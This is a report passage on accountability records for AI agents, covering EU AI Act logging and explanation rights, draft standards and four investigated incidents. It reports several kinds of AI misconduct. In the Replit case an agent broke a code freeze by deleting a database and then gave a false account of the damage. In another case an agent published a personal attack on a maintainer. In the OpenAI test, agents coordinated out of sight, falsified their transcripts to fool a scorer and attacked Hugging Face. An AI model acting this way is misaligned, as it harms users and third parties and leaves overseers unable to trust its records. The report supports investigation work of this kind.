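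Paying suppliers is not among the uses in Annex III, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice firm. Where they do apply, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes, according to SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, which reproduces the official text: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. Finding out which of several agents caused a loss is not a separate purpose. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log that only the harness writes may therefore satisfy the article.

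The retention duty has a similar gap. SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If three companies each control part of a run's record, each must keep its own part, but the retention duties do not require anyone to combine the parts.

Article 14 concerns people rather than records. Logs are weak evidence of compliance because a logged approval does not show what the person understood, as in Zhao and colleagues' email case.

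### A right to an explanation

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

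It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and *Article 86*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, places the article in Chapter IX. On that basis, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the transitional rule for systems already on the market covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices, so a bank could argue that its current credit-scoring system is exempt from Article 86 until somebody redesigns it after December 2027.

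People may already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. In a February 2025 ruling on a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice said the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving the person only a mathematical formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be.

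Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, according to the text published by DATUREX. It therefore mainly adds that right for decisions that a person helps make. If an employee rejects a loan after reading an agent's recommendation, the decision may not be solely automated, but it is still based on the system's output.

Neither right guarantees an explanation that is faithful in the researchers' sense. A bank could ask its agent why it recommended rejection and pass on a plausible answer. The applicant would then have an explanation, but not necessarily the log or any way to test it. The Court's suggestion about different data is more useful because it describes a counterfactual. The bank can change the applicant's income, run the system again and report whether the recommendation changes.

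### What the draft standards leave undecided

Technical standards could specify what the law leaves open. Zhao and colleagues compared six common claims about agents, such as "every external action is logged", with the draft standards available in September 2026.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, requires logs that reveal tampering and lists seven fields as the minimum for each entry. These include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. The payer could therefore meet the minimum by logging a transfer without the account number. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends logging such details. The Task Force's draft also lets each deployment choose its own policy and criteria for compliance.

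A draft on documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, covers data sets and models but leaves complete systems for later, so it defines no field for the step that approves or blocks an agent's transfer. Two logging standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion. Zhao and colleagues had no access to either text, so their criticisms don't cover them.

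They want future guidance to require an independent writer for every class of consequential action, and a routine comparison of its record with the agent's. They also want approvals tied to the exact details the person approved. The invoice firm would routinely compare the payer's log with the bank's statement.

### Fuller records, privacy and cost

Fuller records make an investigation easier but do more damage if stolen. Anyone who steals a ledger of everything that passes between a harness and its model gets every email, invoice and account number the agent handled, and perhaps passwords too. EU data protection law also requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and the possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping everything.

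Storage is a smaller problem. Checking the GPT-5.5 runs required a ledger about 1.08 times the size of the harnesses' own records. The ledger Dai and colleagues used was 2.78 times as large, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Guaranteeing that no decision goes missing can be a bigger problem than storage, as the slowdown in Shaw's log showed.

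Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details, encrypting the record or storing hashes instead of text. They concede they have not shown which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a document is the original, but only if somebody kept the document. Hashes also protect short values poorly. Someone with a list of possible account numbers could hash each one and look for a match, unless the firm had mixed a secret value into the hash.

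Zhao and colleagues propose that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. This works well for a claim the firm has specified in advance. For example, to show that a person approved each transfer, the firm needs the recipient, amount, approval and times, but not the full text of every email.

An investigator often doesn't know in advance which detail will matter. Nobody designing the invoice firm's log would have required it to record the word "verified" in the reader's message. Replay and activation probes also need the agents' complete inputs. The firm could keep complete inputs for a few months under strict access rules, and the few fields behind its public claims for several years. The complete inputs would then still have been available when the false invoice came to light after three weeks, but not if an auditor had discovered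 it the following year.

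## Incidents investigated after the fact

Investigators' evidence in four well-known incidents ranged from a stock exchange's record of every trade to an anonymous statement by the person under suspicion. The incidents differ in who kept the records, and this largely determined which questions the investigators could answer.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares briefly fell by more than 1,000 points, and the market temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Many of the traders were computer programs. They were much simpler than today's agents, but they reacted to one another in a shared market, and no single program caused the fall.

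The records were unusually full. The exchange's audit trail covered every regular transaction in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and linked each one to a trading account. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used it to sort over 15,000 accounts into six categories, including high-frequency traders, ordinary intermediaries, and buyers and sellers with longer-term aims. The traders didn't write this record themselves, and most agent frameworks lack a comparable record kept by a party other than the agents.

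Staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the regulators concluded that one trader had triggered the crash by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to hedge a holding of shares. Each minute, the trader's program offered to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. It did this regardless of price or time and finished within 20 minutes.

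Such a rule makes a program's sales depend on how much others trade. Suppose traders exchange 40,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 7,200 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2010 that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The later version of *The Flash Crash* compared 6 May with the three days before and found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. If so, the programs could have contributed to the crash without an agreement or a new strategy, simply by trading in a way that did no harm on ordinary days.

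Five years later, a trader named Navinder Singh Sarao also became a suspect, and police in London arrested him in April 2015. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders, and said his actions had contributed to the instability behind the crash. He pleaded guilty in November 2016, becoming the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in US futures markets, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016).

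The plea established Sarao's intent, but not whether he helped cause the crash. His lawyers argued that experts had ruled out his involvement in causing it. Fortune (2016) reports that a British judge also doubted his alleged role and pointed out that the day of the crash was only one of 400 trading days in the charges. When a US court sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

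Better trade records would not settle the argument over what caused the crash. Whether it would have happened without the large sale, or without Sarao's orders, depends on how thousands of other traders would have reacted, and nobody can rerun that afternoon to find out. The explanations are also compatible, since the market may have fallen so far only because several things happened together. Even a complete list of transactions would leave out orders that traders cancelled before they were filled, which are part of the evidence about spoofing.

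### A deleted database and the agent's account of it

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service with an AI agent that writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live database of business contacts. The agent had also faked data, according to The Register's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

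The available records were Lemkin's conversation with the agent, Replit's documentation and the saved versions of the database. Lemkin and Replit each investigated, and the press relied mainly on statements by Lemkin and by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. The agent's account mixed true, false and uncheckable statements.

| The agent's statement | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had destroyed live data without permission | Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes | Supported |
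| Nobody could restore the database, because all versions were gone | Replit's documentation, and a successful restoration | False |
| It had "panicked" | None | Unverifiable |

The first and last statements come from a confession quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which the agent also admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgment". As for the second statement, The Stack found that Replit's guide described a rollback function that also reverses database changes. Lemkin believed the agent at first, but then reported, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent had been wrong and the rollback had worked.

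The false statement made the damage look worse than it was, so the agent was not simply minimising its fault. An investigator who trusted the confession because it was self-critical would have given up on data that still existed. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. Only the first would be a fabrication, and to tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what information about rollback was in the model's input. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is even less informative, because a person who had deleted a database might well say the same, and experiments on self-reports have shown that a model can produce a plausible story about its own decision from the text of the run.

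The accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an interview with Masad quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's post mentions only the rollback.

A log of the agent's actions could have shown which command deleted the data, but not whether the agent was right about rollback. The product's documentation and a trial of the rollback function resolved that question. This supports Ezell and colleagues' demand that investigators get information about an agent's tools as well as its activity. Replit's response also points to a cause outside the agent. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, so that an agent working on an app could no longer reach the data the app's customers depend on.

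### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because an AI had evidently written it. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post's author appeared to be an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, a harness that people can install on their own machines.

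The agent's activity on GitHub and its blog was public, but only its operator could see its instructions, the messages it exchanged with the operator and the earlier versions of its configuration file. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no provider held the whole record. The operator later deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026).

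*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the victim's own investigation of the incident. Shambaugh plotted the account's activity, using a method suggested by a reader, and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into this stretch. The operator then came forward anonymously, described the agent as a "social experiment", and published its configuration file. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God".

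In a follow-up post that the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh set out the evidence for three explanations and gave his odds:

- The agent wrote and published the attack on its own: 75 percent.
- The operator ordered or approved it: 20 percent.
- A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat: 5 percent.

The odds are Shambaugh's judgement, not a calculation. The evidence against the last explanation is good, because few people work for 59 hours without a break, or research and write long posts at that speed. But most of the evidence should do little to change the odds between the first two, because an agent ordered to "attack him" would have used the same blog, written in the same style and kept going through the night.

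The main evidence for the first explanation is the operator's own account. The agent's later apology and the fact that it attacked nobody else also support it. The operator wrote that most messages to the agent were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and that the only reaction to the criticism had been "you should act more professional". However, between two sentences denying any part in the attack, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is presumably missing, but there is no log to confirm that.

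The agent also published a configuration file, which matched the operator's version but lacked its last few lines. This is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the agent's blog. The agent's other statements don't help either. In one comment, it mentioned guidance from its operator but also wrote as if it had deployed itself.

Even if the operator told the truth, it is unclear who wrote the aggressive lines in the file. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the lines appeared. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote a few of them, while others read as if a model wrote them. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which might have shown who wrote them, but received only the final text.

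It is easier to establish what the operator permitted. An operator who tells an agent to reply without asking has authorised it to publish unreviewed replies, whoever first thought of the attack. The operator's own account is therefore enough to hold them partly responsible, even without proof that they ordered the attack.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a short text as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

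The two main records were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and chains of thought. Hugging Face published findings from its side of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal investigation. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the investigation's key findings.

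OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reported no important redactions beyond those they disclosed.

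To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see only a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. The check could not find agents that communicated only through other channels. Some agents did use other channels, though probably not much.

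Checking integrity was harder because some agents had falsified their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, showed tool calls that differed from those the agent had run. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out better forgeries. The falsified records violate an assumption behind Zhao and colleagues' proofs about auditable claims, that an agent and its team may omit actions from their records but never invent them.

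The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and their chains of thought suggest that this was why they committed the forgery. Whenever they wrote about tampering, they wrote about fooling this scorer, not people. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, so the investigators could read frank statements of it.

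Most transcripts were extremely long and nobody could read them all, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents involved. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out further errors or deliberate deception by the model.

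The evidence of coordination is nevertheless much stronger than in most suspected cases of collusion, because a record of the agents' exchange survives. Agents assigned each other work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others, which agents pursuing only their own scores would have had little reason to do. A recruiter urged one of them to "please honor commit". This resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, in which each party may object if another backs out. But an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken the assignments as instructions, and the investigators had no mandate to determine whether they did.

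The fuller records also changed the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Drawing on Hugging Face's report, Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

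The sequence of events supports this reading of the motive. The agents had found a universal way to produce the flags within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary, and they attacked Hugging Face days later. They could already produce the flags, so flags alone can't have been their goal. This is close to the behavioural test of intention, in which an investigator gives an agent an outcome and watches whether it keeps acting. OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, but a test of intention has to use the agents' beliefs, even false ones.

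OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, so the investigators could not rerun its agents to see whether the attack would have happened without a particular message or coordinator. They could not say how much the coordination had helped, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. After the reports came out, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* described further affected websites, including a chemistry teacher's, where agents had left data for other agents. According to the AI Incident Database, outside researchers reconstructed how agents had used a German wiki in a related case from May, and OpenAI disputed that this was hacking.

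### From single cases to rates

The Replit agent gave a false account of the damage it had done, the matplotlib records were not enough to determine whether a person had ordered the attack, and agents at OpenAI falsified transcripts that investigators later had to rely on. Each case shows that such a failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the incidents people learn about are not a representative sample. Lemkin and Shambaugh both wrote publicly about what had happened to them, but a user who believed the Replit agent and gave up on the database might never have discovered that its account was false.

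OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the investigators received transcripts chosen because the agents had used the message board, where instructions for falsifying tool calls were circulating. The 7 percent of transcripts that were falsified is therefore not a rate for agents in general.

Calculating how often incidents occur requires a count of all runs, including the uneventful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute provided such a count after its own agents misbehaved during security tests in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two tasks. That is at most 16 percent of attempts, since one attempt may have included several instances. The models had their safety filters turned off, so the figure is weak evidence of how an agent that pays invoices would behave. It also measures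 only misconduct. To learn how often investigators cannot establish who decided what, researchers would have to sample incidents without regard to how well each investigation turned out.
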